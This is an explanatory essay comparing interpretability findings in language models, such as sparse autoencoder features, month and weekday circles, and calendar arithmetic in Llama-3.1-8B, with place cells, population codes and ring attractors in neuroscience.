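This is a claim about mechanism, and anyone can check the algebra. But it relates a transformer to a model of the hippocampus, so it applies to the hippocampus itself only as far as that model is accurate. It also depends on the modified position code, which carries a running estimate from step to step. Haiku's counting heads make a fresh estimate at each token, so the result isn't further evidence that their features resemble place cells.

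### Language models in grid worlds

Researchers have also looked for spatial codes in ordinary language models. In *From Text to Space*, Martorell (2025) had Llama models move an agent to a goal on a 5 × 5 grid, which the prompt described in one of six formats. Inspired by place cells, he tested whether the activity of each unit in Llama-3.1-8B correlated with the agent's presence in each square. Some units tracked position regardless of the format, and some of these were also more active on unrelated questions about space.

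These correlations support a response claim. Every prompt stated where the agent was, so the model could read the position instead of working it out from movements. Regressions fitted to one format did much worse on the others, so most of what the model represented about the grid was specific to the format.

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) set a task in which the model does have to work out positions. They trained small GPT-2 models on walks around 4 × 4 grids, written as lists of directions and arbitrary two-letter place names. One model learned to predict the next step of random walks. A second was given a walk that visited every place once and learned to output the shortest path between two of the places. A third started as a copy of the second and was trained further on random walks.

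In the random-walk model, the places formed a recognisable grid in the activations by layer 7, and a linear probe could read the coordinates with an R² of about 0.93 by layer 8. The activations therefore contain the position, but the model might still recompute it from the listed moves each time instead of using this stored information. To test this, Baumgartner and colleagues zeroed the activations for all past direction words from a chosen layer onward and checked whether the model could still complete a loop back to an earlier place.

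For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was close to zero when they did this in the early layers, but 100% from layer 8 onwards. By then the model had moved the information it needed out of the direction words. In the two shortest-path models, accuracy recovered only gradually from layer to layer, so these models kept relying on the listed moves throughout. The extra training on random walks made the third model's activations look more like a grid and helped it on new tasks, but it still relied on those moves. A researcher who judged the models by how their activations looked could have missed this reliance.

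The models' performance also differs. The random-walk model predicted valid next steps on larger 5 × 5 grids 98.3% of the time. The original shortest-path model solved every problem of the kind it had trained on, but only 3.6% of problems that required crossing a 5 × 5 grid edge to edge. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they fit the idea that only the random-walk model had learned something general about space.

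Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that the shortest-path models work by ongoing path integration. The term is an awkward fit for these models, as it is for Haiku's counting heads, because both look back at earlier tokens. The random-walk model is closer to the neuroscience meaning because it turns the moves into a position and then no longer needs them.

"Map-like" reasonably describes that model's code, but the causal test does not establish that the model uses the two coordinates the probe found. Zeroing the direction words shows only that the information is no longer located there. The experiment on Haiku's character count went further by replacing one value with another. The equivalent here would be to shift the activations from one square's coordinates to another's and check whether the model then predicts the moves and place names for the new square.

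## Sparse features described as a population code

When Luo and colleagues removed the most place-like units from a vision network's activity, they could still predict the agent's position from the rest. If many units share information about a quantity, it makes sense to describe the group as a whole. Bhalla and colleagues did this for the language model Llama-3.1-8B by plotting tuning curves for sparse autoencoder features and comparing them to population codes in the brain.

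If an autoencoder's features look like cells, the model may use a population code, or the autoencoder may have produced the cell-like features while representing something else. Recordings from neurons don't have this ambiguity.

### Tuning curves for years

Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama short sentences that differed in one quantity, such as a temperature, a person's age, a colour or a year. They recorded the residual stream at the last token in layer 19. The activations for days of the week lay around a circle, and those for years along a helix. When the researchers moved the activations in small steps from the average for one value to the average for the next, the model's predictions changed smoothly, for example from Wednesday to Thursday. This supports the claim that the curves encode these quantities, but the experiment didn't involve the autoencoder features.

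They then trained five types of autoencoder on activations from 500 million tokens of text. The standard type penalizes total activity. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. TopK keeps only the k strongest features on each token, and BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch of tokens. Matryoshka trains nested groups of features within one dictionary. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and the analysis included only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

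For each autoencoder, the researchers plotted the ten most relevant features across 199 years. The features responded smoothly over limited, overlapping ranges. In most autoencoders, some features peaked every ten years, following the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. A feature for years ending in 7 and one for the 1990s indicate 1997 only when combined.

A feature that peaks every ten years resembles a grid cell on a straight track more than a place cell, because a grid cell's firing also repeats at regular intervals. But Llama-3.1 splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so 1997 becomes "199" followed by "7". A simpler explanation may be that, at the last token, a feature for years ending in 7 responds mainly to that final digit.

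### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways features can represent a curve. In compact capture, a small fixed group of features reconstructs the whole curve, with one feature for each dimension the curve occupies. A circle occupies two dimensions, so two features are enough. Their strengths could be 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, where θ is the position on the circle. Subtracting 1 from each gives the circle's two coordinates. Both features are active almost everywhere, so neither has a narrow receptive field.

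In shattering, each feature responds to its own stretch of the curve, and few features are active at once. A longer curve needs more features, even if it occupies no more dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues compare these features to place cells, which fire one after another as an animal crosses a room.

Dilution is less orderly than shattering. Several features are active at every point, and the active group changes gradually along the curve. There are often about ten times as many features as dimensions. Many of these features have what neuroscientists call mixed selectivity, meaning that they respond to combinations of variables or to several unrelated ranges. Bhalla and colleagues use "tiling" for both shattering and dilution.

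To test the scheme, they made artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 features and varied how many could be active at once. Compact capture worked best with a limit of about four active features and worsened at lower or higher limits. At high limits, many redundant features were active for each point, as in dilution.

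The autoencoders trained on Llama were also in the diluted regime. The researchers added features one at a time, starting with those that explained the most variance, and measured how well each group reconstructed a curve. Accuracy levelled off only after they had used many more features than the curve had dimensions. Goodfire, the company where much of the work took place, gives the temperature curve as an example in its summary, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* One feature responds at the cold end and another at the hot end, so each feature's label describes only part of the curve.

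Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the most troublesome regime for interpretation, but it is closer to a population code than pure shattering is. A population code needs overlap, as in the cricket's wind neurons, and a perfectly shattered curve would work more like a list of categories. Place fields overlap too, so the comparison between shattering and place cells is only approximate.

### Grouping features by when they are active

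Describing a population requires knowing which features belong to it. Grouping features with similar directions can miss some members, because the two features that capture a circle can be at right angles, and features for distant parts of a curve may have little in common. In Haiku, neighbouring character-count features do point in similar directions, so this method can find neighbours but still miss the rest of the population.

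Bhalla and colleagues looked instead at which features are active at the same time. They recorded each feature i as sᵢ = 1 when active and −1 when inactive, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ).

The first sum runs over pairs of features and the second over single features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, once the model has accounted for all the other features. Two features that are both common, or that both accompany a third, therefore don't get a strong coupling for that reason alone.

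The couplings are mostly positive in compact capture, where the features are active together, and mostly negative in shattering, where one feature's activity largely rules out the others'. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings. Bhalla and colleagues group features by the size of the coupling and ignore its sign, since features that exclude each other may still belong to the same curve.

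They compared five measures on a small test set with three features each for colours, days and temperatures. The Ising couplings separated the three families clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often one feature is active when another is. The similarity of the features' directions and the correlation between their strengths did not separate them clearly.

The researchers then applied the Ising method to a BatchTopK autoencoder without specifying which quantities to look for. The method recovered temperature, colour and political bias, and found a family of features they had not known about, which represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They warn that the method is still unreliable because features with mixed selectivity make the groups less distinct.

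The link with neuroscience has been useful in practice here. In 2006, Elad Schneidman and colleagues applied the same kind of model to populations of neurons and found that interactions between pairs accounted for most of the correlations in the whole group. Bhalla and colleagues cite that work as a precedent for their method.

### How the autoencoder shapes its features

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) examine how much of a feature's tuning comes from the autoencoder. They define a feature's receptive field as the set of all activation vectors for which its strength is above zero. The encoder, the part of the autoencoder that computes the strengths, limits the shapes this set can take. In a standard or JumpReLU autoencoder, the set is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In a TopK autoencoder, the feature's strength must also be among the k largest,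 which produces regions shaped like pyramids.

A short calculation shows what a flat boundary does to a circle. Suppose the activations are x = (cos θ, sin θ), and a feature has a direction of length 1 at angle φ and a threshold c. Its strength is

[x · w − c]₊ = [cos(θ − φ) − c]₊,

where w is the feature's direction. Apart from a scaling factor, this is the formula that Keemink and van Rossum use for the cricket's wind neurons. Any feature of this type whose boundary cuts the circle therefore has a single bump-shaped tuning curve, whatever the model does with the information.

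A flat boundary can also cut off one side of a helix. It then cuts through every turn, so the feature peaks once per turn. Since Llama's representations of years lie along a helix, this type of encoder should produce features that peak at regular intervals. If one turn spans ten years, the peaks will be ten years apart.

Hindupur and colleagues also tested what different encoders miss, using clusters of points in two dimensions, some far from the centre and others close to it. A straight line can separate a far cluster from the rest, but not a near one. They scored each feature by how closely its active region matched a cluster, with 1 for a perfect match. The best standard and JumpReLU features scored 1 for a far cluster but at most 0.5 for a near one. Features from SpaDE, an autoencoder they designed to measure distances from learned points, scored 1 for both. They conclude that types of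 autoencoder are not interchangeable. In Bhalla and colleagues' plots for days of the week, TopK features divide the space by angle and standard features divide it with straight cuts.

It also matters that strengths can't be negative. In *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks*, Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues (2018) studied networks that give similar outputs to similar inputs and whose units never go below zero. They showed mathematically that for symmetric manifolds, such as a circle, the best solutions have localised receptive fields. They suggest this is one reason the brain has place cells.

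The argument depends on a simple fact about non-negative numbers. According to *A Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Manifolds* (2019), the training aims to preserve the similarity of inputs that are close together and to give dissimilar inputs outputs at right angles. If the outputs for two inputs are h and h′, they are at right angles when

h₁h′₁ + h₂h′₂ + … + hₙh′ₙ = 0.

None of these terms can be negative, so each must be zero, which means no unit is active for both inputs. Each unit must therefore be active only for inputs that are similar to one another. Simulations in *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) produced localised fields that cover a ring, as the theory predicts. Pehlevan and Chklovskii (2019), in *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms*, argue that a brain could plausibly learn this way, because the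 strength of each connection can change based only on the activity of the two neurons it joins.

Sparse autoencoders have a different training objective, so this theory doesn't apply to them directly. Amil, Freire and Verschure (2024) provide a more direct test in *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder*. They trained autoencoders with 1,000 units on images from four virtual environments. One version was trained only to reconstruct the images, while the other also had a penalty for units being active together, which made its activity sparse.

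Most units in the sparse version had one or two place fields, whereas many units in the other version were active almost everywhere. A linear decoder could recover the agent's position equally well from either version. The place-like units came from the sparsity penalty, and they formed without any experience of movement, since the images were in random order. Amil and colleagues repeated the experiment with sounds and got units tuned to particular frequencies. When some frequencies were more common in the training data, more units became tuned to them.

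Amil and colleagues present this as a model of the hippocampus, so a defender of the analogy could reply that real place cells may arise in the same way, which would make them more like sparse features. But a place cell's output goes to other neurons, while the autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues trained are not part of Llama, which doesn't use their output. So tuning curves from such an autoencoder can't show that Llama itself divides the years among separate units.

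### What different dictionaries agree on

The main evidence that the cells belong to the model comes from Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues describe the ranges of the character-count features as "in some sense canonical", because dictionaries of different sizes produced much the same ones. They suggest that the start of the line anchors the features by fixing where the first one must begin. A circle has no starting point, which could explain why autoencoders trained on an artificial circle, described earlier, cut it into ever shorter arcs as their dictionaries grew.

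However, all the dictionaries in this comparison were crosscoders. Their agreement shows that the features don't depend much on dictionary size, but a different type of encoder might divide the line differently.

Bhalla and colleagues compared different types of autoencoder, though on Llama rather than Haiku. Feature directions matched poorly from one autoencoder to another, and feature activity on random text matched only slightly better. When they used only inputs from one manifold, such as the days of the week, the activity patterns agreed strongly. They conclude that the autoencoders share the geometry of the curve even though their individual features differ.

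This is good evidence that the curves are part of Llama, while the division into cells depends at least partly on the tool. Haiku may be an exception, because the anchor at the start of the line could favour one division over others. In either case, it is safer to describe the group of features than the individual features. Bhalla and colleagues add that this could explain why strengthening a single feature often fails to control a model. If the feature covers only one patch of a curve, strengthening it may push the activations off the curve instead of along it.

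### One circle, two sets of units

Neuroscientists have described the same problem in more general terms. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) defines the geometry of a code by the distances between the activity patterns for every pair of stimuli. The units' tuning curves determine these distances, but different tuning curves can produce the same distances, because rotating or shifting all the patterns together changes the curves without changing how far apart the patterns are.

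The four cricket neurons from the first worked example illustrate this. With the lowest threshold, their responses to wind from direction θ are 1 + cos θ, 1 + sin θ, 1 − cos θ and 1 − sin θ. A second set has only two units, with responses √2(1 + cos θ) and √2(1 + sin θ). The last column of the table gives the distance between the pattern for each direction and the pattern for 0 degrees.

| Direction | Four units | Two units | Distance from 0 degrees, either set |
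|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2, 1, 0, 1 | 2.83, 1.41 | 0 |
| 30° | 1.87, 1.5, 0.13, 0.5 | 2.64, 2.12 | 0.73 |
| 90° | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 1.41, 2.83 | 2 |
| 180° | 0, 1, 2, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 2.83 |

In both sets, the squared distance between any two directions separated by an angle d is 4 − 4 cos d. Both form a circle, but the first set looks like a small population of direction cells spaced around it, and the second looks like a pair of coordinates. Apart from the factor √2, the second set is the earlier example of compact capture.

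Kriegeskorte and Wei explain that if the noise is equally strong in every direction and doesn't depend on the stimulus, the geometry determines how well any two stimuli can be told apart. The geometry doesn't show whether a few selective units carry the information or many units share it. An experimenter can settle that question in a brain by recording from the neurons. The choice of units is much freer in a residual stream, because the layers read from it and write to it through matrices that could work just as well with rotated coordinates.

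McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found such rotations between separately trained networks. An autoencoder trained on one copy of Pythia-70m, a small language model, reconstructed the activations of another copy worse than a constant guess. After a single rotation of the second copy's activations, the same autoencoder worked almost as well as on the first. McCann's networks are small, so the result may not extend to models the size of Llama or Haiku.

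Tuning width, by contrast, changes the geometry. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that broadly tuned units trace nearly a circle in two dimensions. Narrowly tuned units trace a curve that bends through many dimensions, on which orientations 30 degrees apart may be as distant from each other as orientations 90 degrees apart. The six dimensions of Haiku's representation of character count are therefore a property of the model and don't depend on how a crosscoder divides the curve.

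### Spiking noise and interference

Population codes in brains and networks also have to cope with different sources of error. A neuron responds to the same stimulus with a varying number of spikes. Kriegeskorte and Wei measure the resulting precision with Fisher information, which indicates how sensitive a response is to small changes in the stimulus. For a neuron with average response f(θ) and the most common model of spiking noise, it is

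J(θ) = f′(θ)² / f(θ),

where f′(θ) is the slope of the tuning curve. If the neurons' noise is independent, their information adds up. The smallest difference that an observer can detect is at best proportional to 1/√J, so four times as many similar neurons can halve it. This is a major reason for using a population, since averaging over many neurons cancels much of their noise.

A language model has no spiking noise, so the same prompt produces the same activations every time, apart from tiny rounding effects. If Haiku represents a line of 42 characters as having 45, it will make the same mistake every time it runs on that prompt. Reading the count from more features would not help, because they all draw on the same faulty estimate. Haiku's count does become more accurate when more attention heads contribute, because the heads add new information about the line.

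Researchers can still treat the variation between prompts with the same true count, about 5 characters for Haiku, as a kind of noise. But errors from one estimate affect all the features together, so the rule for adding up independent information doesn't apply.

The other source of error is interference, which occurs when a model packs many values into few dimensions. Interference explains the ringing in Haiku's boundary heads, where the similarity between codes falls below zero and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a toy circle of 150 points. Ideally, each point's vector would be similar to its neighbours' vectors and at right angles to all the others. This is easy to arrange in 150 dimensions, and they then found the closest approximation in five.

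The similarity in the ideal version depends only on how far apart two points are, with a sharp peak at zero. Any such pattern is a sum of waves, and a sharp peak needs many of them, including fast ones that cancel the slow ones away from the peak. In five dimensions there is room for only a constant, which takes one dimension, and the two slowest waves, which take two each. If the peak is very narrow, these components are almost equally strong, and the similarity at separation d becomes

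(1 + 2 cos d + 2 cos 2d) / 5.

| Separation | Similarity in 5 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 |
| 36° | 0.65 |
| 72° | 0.00 |
| 108° | −0.25 |
| 144° | 0.00 |
| 180° | 0.20 |

Without the fast waves, the slow ones no longer cancel. The peak widens, and the similarity turns negative before rising to 0.20 on the opposite side of the circle, where it should be zero. A unit that uses a dot product to detect one point would therefore also respond weakly to the opposite point. This error is systematic, and adding more units that read from the same five dimensions would not remove it.

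Gurnee and colleagues got a similar result without waves. They simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same ringing. The real features, probes and average activations for the character count show this pattern, and so do the codes for rows and columns in tables.

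Brains could face a related problem. Kriegeskorte and Wei simulate two neurons that represent 30 stimuli along a line, then fold the line so that its two halves lie close together. Neighbouring stimuli remain as easy to tell apart as before, but stimuli on opposite halves become easier to confuse, especially when the noise is high. Firing rates can't be negative, though, so the dot product of two firing patterns can't be either. The residual stream has no such limit, which allows the negative part of the ringing.

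More dimensions make the peak narrower, but they don't necessarily reduce the ringing. Gurnee and colleagues found that the similarity peaks for Haiku's character count sharpened over the first four layers, as the estimate improved, while the secondary peaks grew higher.

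## Months and weekdays on a circle, and the term ring attractor

Language models arrange the months of the year in a circle, and the days of the week in another. Head direction cells also represent the direction an animal faces as a position on a ring. Neuroscientists explain this with a ring attractor, a circuit whose bump of activity moves around the ring when the animal turns. Using the same term for the months could mislead, because it suggests that a model finds the month six months after August by starting at August's place on the circle and moving halfway round. Researchers have traced how Llama-3.1-8B answers this question, and it uses a different method.

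### How the bump holds its place

A ring attractor has to keep its activity going while each neuron's activity tends to die away. A basic equation for neuron i is

τ drᵢ/dt = −rᵢ + [b + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ rⱼ]₊.

Here rᵢ is the activity of neuron i, τ sets how quickly it changes, b is a constant input that every neuron receives, and Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. The term −rᵢ makes activity decay, so a neuron stays active only if its total input replaces what it loses. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) use an equation of this form in *Back to the Continuous Attractor* to study how such networks fail.

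The connections determine which patterns can sustain themselves. A simple choice for N neurons with preferred directions θᵢ is

Wᵢⱼ = (J_E cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) − J_I) / N,

where J_E is the strength of the excitation between neighbours and J_I the strength of a broad inhibition that reaches every neuron equally.

Suppose there are very many neurons, with b = 1, J_E = 4 and J_I = 2, and the activity forms a bump around some direction ψ, equal to 1.57 cos(θ − ψ) within 90 degrees of ψ and zero elsewhere. The average activity over the whole ring is then 0.5, so the broad inhibition is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which cancels the constant input. The remaining input, the excitation, is 1.57 cos(θ − ψ). This is the bump we started with, so the activity doesn't change.

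The calculation works for any ψ, so the bump can rest at any angle and does not return if it is moved around the ring. Its height, however, is fixed. If every response rose by 10%, the excitation would also rise by 10% and could support the taller bump, but the inhibition would grow from 1 to 1.1. Each active neuron would then receive 0.1 too little input, and the bump would shrink back.

Khona and Fiete describe a common way to move the bump as the animal turns, using two copies of the ring. In one copy, each neuron most strongly excites neurons slightly to its left, and in the other, neurons slightly to its right. Either copy alone would keep the bump moving around the ring, but when the two are coupled, these effects cancel out. A signal that the head is turning strengthens one copy, and the bump moves for as long as the signal lasts. Its position is therefore a running total of the animal's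 turns.

Random noise also moves the bump, and the network can't correct this because every position is equally stable. The variance of the error is proportional to time and inversely proportional to the number of neurons, so a circuit with four times as many neurons drifts half as far in the same time.

### Evidence from rodents and flies

Khona and Fiete describe what researchers should find in a ring attractor. Its activity should stay close to a small set of states and return to them quickly after a disturbance. The same states should persist over time, in different surroundings, during sleep, and after the guiding input is removed. If the circuit adds up movements, equal turns should also correspond to equal distances along the ring. The most important test is whether the states persist when the input changes or is missing, because a feedforward network's activity can also stay close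 to a small set of states and return quickly after a disturbance.

The rodent head direction system passes all of these tests. Early recordings showed that pairs of cells kept the same relationship when the animals moved to new environments. Later studies recorded enough cells at once to show that the activity of the whole circuit of several thousand neurons lies on a one-dimensional ring. When natural fluctuations moved the activity off the ring, it returned. The same ring appeared during REM sleep, when the animal's eyes and balance organs were not signaling any turns.

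In fruit flies, researchers can see the ring directly. Part of the fly's compass circuit is physically ring-shaped, and a peak of activity travels around it as the fly turns. Anatomists have traced all the connections in this small circuit, and the connections match the design with two offset rings. Khona and Fiete add that nobody has yet mapped the circuit's full range of states. The circuit may also help the fly track its position in two dimensions, in which case a single ring would not describe everything it does.

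Other circular codes in the brain may work without an attractor. Cells in the primary visual cortex are tuned to the orientation of edges, and Khona and Fiete lean towards models in which signals from the eye drive these cells directly, because vision has to respond quickly to new input and moving a bump takes time. They lean this way even though the cells' spontaneous activity in sleep resembles their tuned responses, as it would in a ring attractor. They also think place cells might be better described as combining several inputs, since place cells remap between environments and the relationships between them do not last through long periods of sleep. So even a close resemblance between a language-model feature and a place cell would not show that the model contains an attractor.

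### A ring that almost any change breaks

The perfect ring attractor in the example depends on connections that look the same from every direction, and it breaks easily. Ságodi and colleagues made small random changes to the connections in a six-neuron model of the fly compass, where the bump's resting positions had formed a continuous hexagon. After the changes, only 2 to 12 isolated resting positions remained. Some of these were stable, and the bump drifted slowly towards them from everywhere else. In another common design, even the unaltered network had only as many stable positions as neurons.

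Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem about slow dynamics to show that a ring attractor can approximately survive the constant changes in biological connections. If the changes are small enough, a closed loop close to the original ring remains. Activity still flows quickly towards this loop, but can then drift slowly along it. If the bump drifts by at most 0.1 degrees per second, the error after 30 seconds is at most 3 degrees, which may not matter to an animal that will soon see a landmark.

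In practice, then, "ring attractor" means that activity returns to the ring much faster than it drifts along it.

### Circles in language models

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025, first posted in May 2024) brought the weekday and month circles to wide attention. At the time, many researchers expected each concept in a language model to have a single direction. Engels and colleagues looked for concepts that need more than one. They grouped sparse autoencoder features with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the shapes these formed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations rebuilt from some groups formed circles with the weekdays or months in calendar order.

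They then gave models questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, although it has the circles too, so a model can have a circular code for months without being able to calculate with it.

To test whether the better models use the circle, the researchers trained a probe that maps the activation at the day's token to the point

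(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)),

where α is the number of the day. They moved this point to the position of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token. When the researchers tried points all over the plane, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

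This is good evidence that the models read the starting day from the circle. Engels and colleagues also described the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Their intervention doesn't establish this, because it changes the input to the calculation, and any method of calculating would give a different answer for a different starting day. Their finding that the same models failed at plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7, should also have prompted some caution, because moving around a seven-day circle would perform that same calculation.

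### Why the months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to how often words appear near each other. They start with word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. An embedding is a table with one vector for each word, and the training sets the vectors so that the dot product of two words approximates

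log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ).

Here Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j appear close together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are how often each appears overall. The value is high for words that appear together more often than they would by chance.

For months, this value depends mostly on how far apart they are in the calendar. June and July appear together about as often, relative to chance, as October and November. In a table of all pairs of months, each row is then the row above shifted by one place. The main patterns in any such table are waves, so the vector for month i has the coordinates

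a₁cos(2πi/12), a₁sin(2πi/12), a₂cos(4πi/12), a₂sin(4πi/12), …

The first two coordinates trace a circle once a year. The later ones complete two or more turns a year and add ripples.

How round the result looks depends on the relative sizes of the waves. Karkada and colleagues found that the association between months falls off roughly exponentially with distance. This gives

aₙ² = 2σ / (1 + π²n²σ²),

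where σ measures how slowly the association fades, in units of half a year. If σ is 1, then a₁² is about 0.184 and a₂² about 0.049. The yearly wave therefore accounts for 3.7 times as much variance as the next, and a plot of the two leading dimensions shows a circle. Years of history don't wrap around, so the same theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them. The predictions matched both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models.

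Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia statistics, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in the right order around a circle. (They left out "May", which has other meanings.) Many other words carry seasonal information. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" appears more often with "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

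A word embedding contains the circle even though it is a lookup table. It has no layers, no time steps and no activity, so it cannot hold or move a bump as a ring attractor does. The circle is therefore evidence about how a model encodes months, and researchers need other evidence to show that an attractor maintains it.

### What could act as dynamics in a transformer

An attractor needs states that change step by step under some rule. In a transformer, the obvious candidate for a step is a layer, so we can check whether a point pushed off the month circle returns to it a few layers later. This is only loosely comparable to a recurrent circuit, which applies the same connections repeatedly, because Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 layers, each with its own weights.

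Persistence is also weaker evidence of a ring attractor in a language model than in a brain. In the equation above, a neuron's activity decays without input from other neurons, so a lasting bump is evidence of feedback. A vector in the residual stream stays the same unless a layer adds to it. If the position on the month circle is the same at layer 10 as at layer 5, the simplest explanation is that no layer changed it. A more informative test would push the activation off the circle and, separately, along it. In a ring attractor, later layers would undo the push off the circle but not the push along it.

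Text generation provides another kind of step, because each word the model writes becomes part of its next input. This loop can run for thousands of steps with the same weights. A month could persist this way, since the word "August" stays in the input after the model writes it. That doesn't require an attractor, any more than keeping a date in a notebook does. But the loop passes through discrete words, so a small shift on the circle would be lost unless it changed what the model wrote. Researchers could look for something closer to a ring attractor by shifting the activations slightly at one token and checking whether the shift survives over many later ones.

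Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, treated the layers of Llama 3.1 8B as steps in time. They averaged the residual stream over 1,000 text samples and plotted its path in the two dimensions that varied most. They "teleported" the activation to points on a grid in this plane and followed it through the next 12 half-layers. After teleports at layers 7, 15 and 23, the activation tended to return towards its normal path. After teleports at the very start or near the end, it often ended far from that path. In their abstract, they place the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, but in these results the recovery was best in the middle of the model.

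The experiment shows that the middle layers can reduce some large disturbances. It is weak evidence for any kind of attractor and does not test for a ring. The perturbation results come from a single prompt, and the two dimensions describe the general path of the activations, not months, weekdays or any other circular quantity. Each teleport also removed everything outside the plane, an unusually severe disturbance that the researchers acknowledge may not reveal how the model responds to subtle ones. Even a complete return to the original path would satisfy only the part of Khona and Fiete's tests that a feedforward network can pass. Fernando and Guitchounts use the cautious term "pseudo-attractor".

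None of these studies of language models reports a ring attractor, and none included the full set of tests that established one in rodents. Recurrent networks are better candidates for ring attractors. Khona and Fiete cite several artificial networks that developed attractor dynamics when trained on tasks requiring memory or integration.

### Six months after August

A ring attractor would find the month six months after August by moving its bump of activity 180 degrees around the ring. A transformer could do the equivalent without an attractor by rotating the month circle in a single step. Boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do rotate a curve, which they use to compare the character count with the line width. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses rotation for calendar arithmetic.

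The test questions covered months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, as well as ordinary sums. When the amount added was at most one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions. Most errors came when the answer had to wrap around to the start of the cycle.

To find where the calculation happens, the researchers looked for small sets of dimensions that they could swap between prompts. For example, they moved the dimensions that seemed to hold the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April". If these dimensions hold the starting month, the answer should become December. At the final token, such swaps succeeded more than 95% of the time just before the feedforward network in layer 18. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points,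 while swapping dimensions for the answer began to work. So layer 18 combines the two inputs. But probes could not reliably find a circle of months at the final token until layers 22 to 25.

Layer 18 produces an ordinary sum. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the month that corresponds to 14. Accuracy after this kind of copying was about the same as the model's normal accuracy for months, and at least 40% for all three kinds of calendar and clock question.

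The reverse experiment gives stronger evidence. Researchers copied the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model answered 14. Across the month prompts, it gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large. It never answered with a month. It also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. A calculation on a circle of twelve months could not have preserved that difference, because both numbers would be the same point.

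The model sometimes computed the right sum even when it gave the wrong month. For "twenty months after October" the sum is 30, which corresponds to June. When the model got a month question wrong, transplanting its result into an addition problem gave the correct total 63% of the time. Many of its mistakes therefore happen after the addition, when it converts the number back into a month.

### Addition on circles of the wrong size

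The sum is also stored on circles, but their periods suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary addition and found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On a circle with period T, the number n is at an angle of 360 × n/T degrees, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. The table shows this calculation for six months after August and includes a circle of period 12 for comparison.

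| Period | August (8) | Six | Sum (14) | February (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | 144° |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | 72° |
| 12 | 240° | 180° | 60° | 60° |

On a circle with a period of 12, the sum, 14, would have the same angle as 2, which is February, so the model could answer in one step. Llama's circles have periods of 5 and 10, which put 14 and 2 at different angles, so the model still has to convert 14 into 2.

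The numbers 4 and 14 have the same position on each of the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, but different positions on the circle of period 20. All six periods divide evenly into 100, so 14 and 114 share a position on every circle. This fits the answers that were 100 too large. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit in calendar questions because they never require it.

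Addition in layer 18 depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's feedforward network. Switching these off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that network instead reduced it only to 86%. The neurons used for months and weekdays are subsets of the ones used for addition.

The 28 neurons all have repeating tuning curves and fall into groups by period. One neuron with period 10 responds similarly to seven hours after 06:00 and seventeen hours after 16:00, whose sums are 13 and 33. Two neurons with period 2 distinguish odd sums from even ones, and switching off only these two made the model more likely to give a neighbouring answer.

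The neurons in this type of network multiply two quantities that they read from the residual stream. For calendar and clock questions, about 17 of the 28 take the starting point from one factor and the number to be added from the other. A standard identity shows why multiplication is useful for adding angles:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

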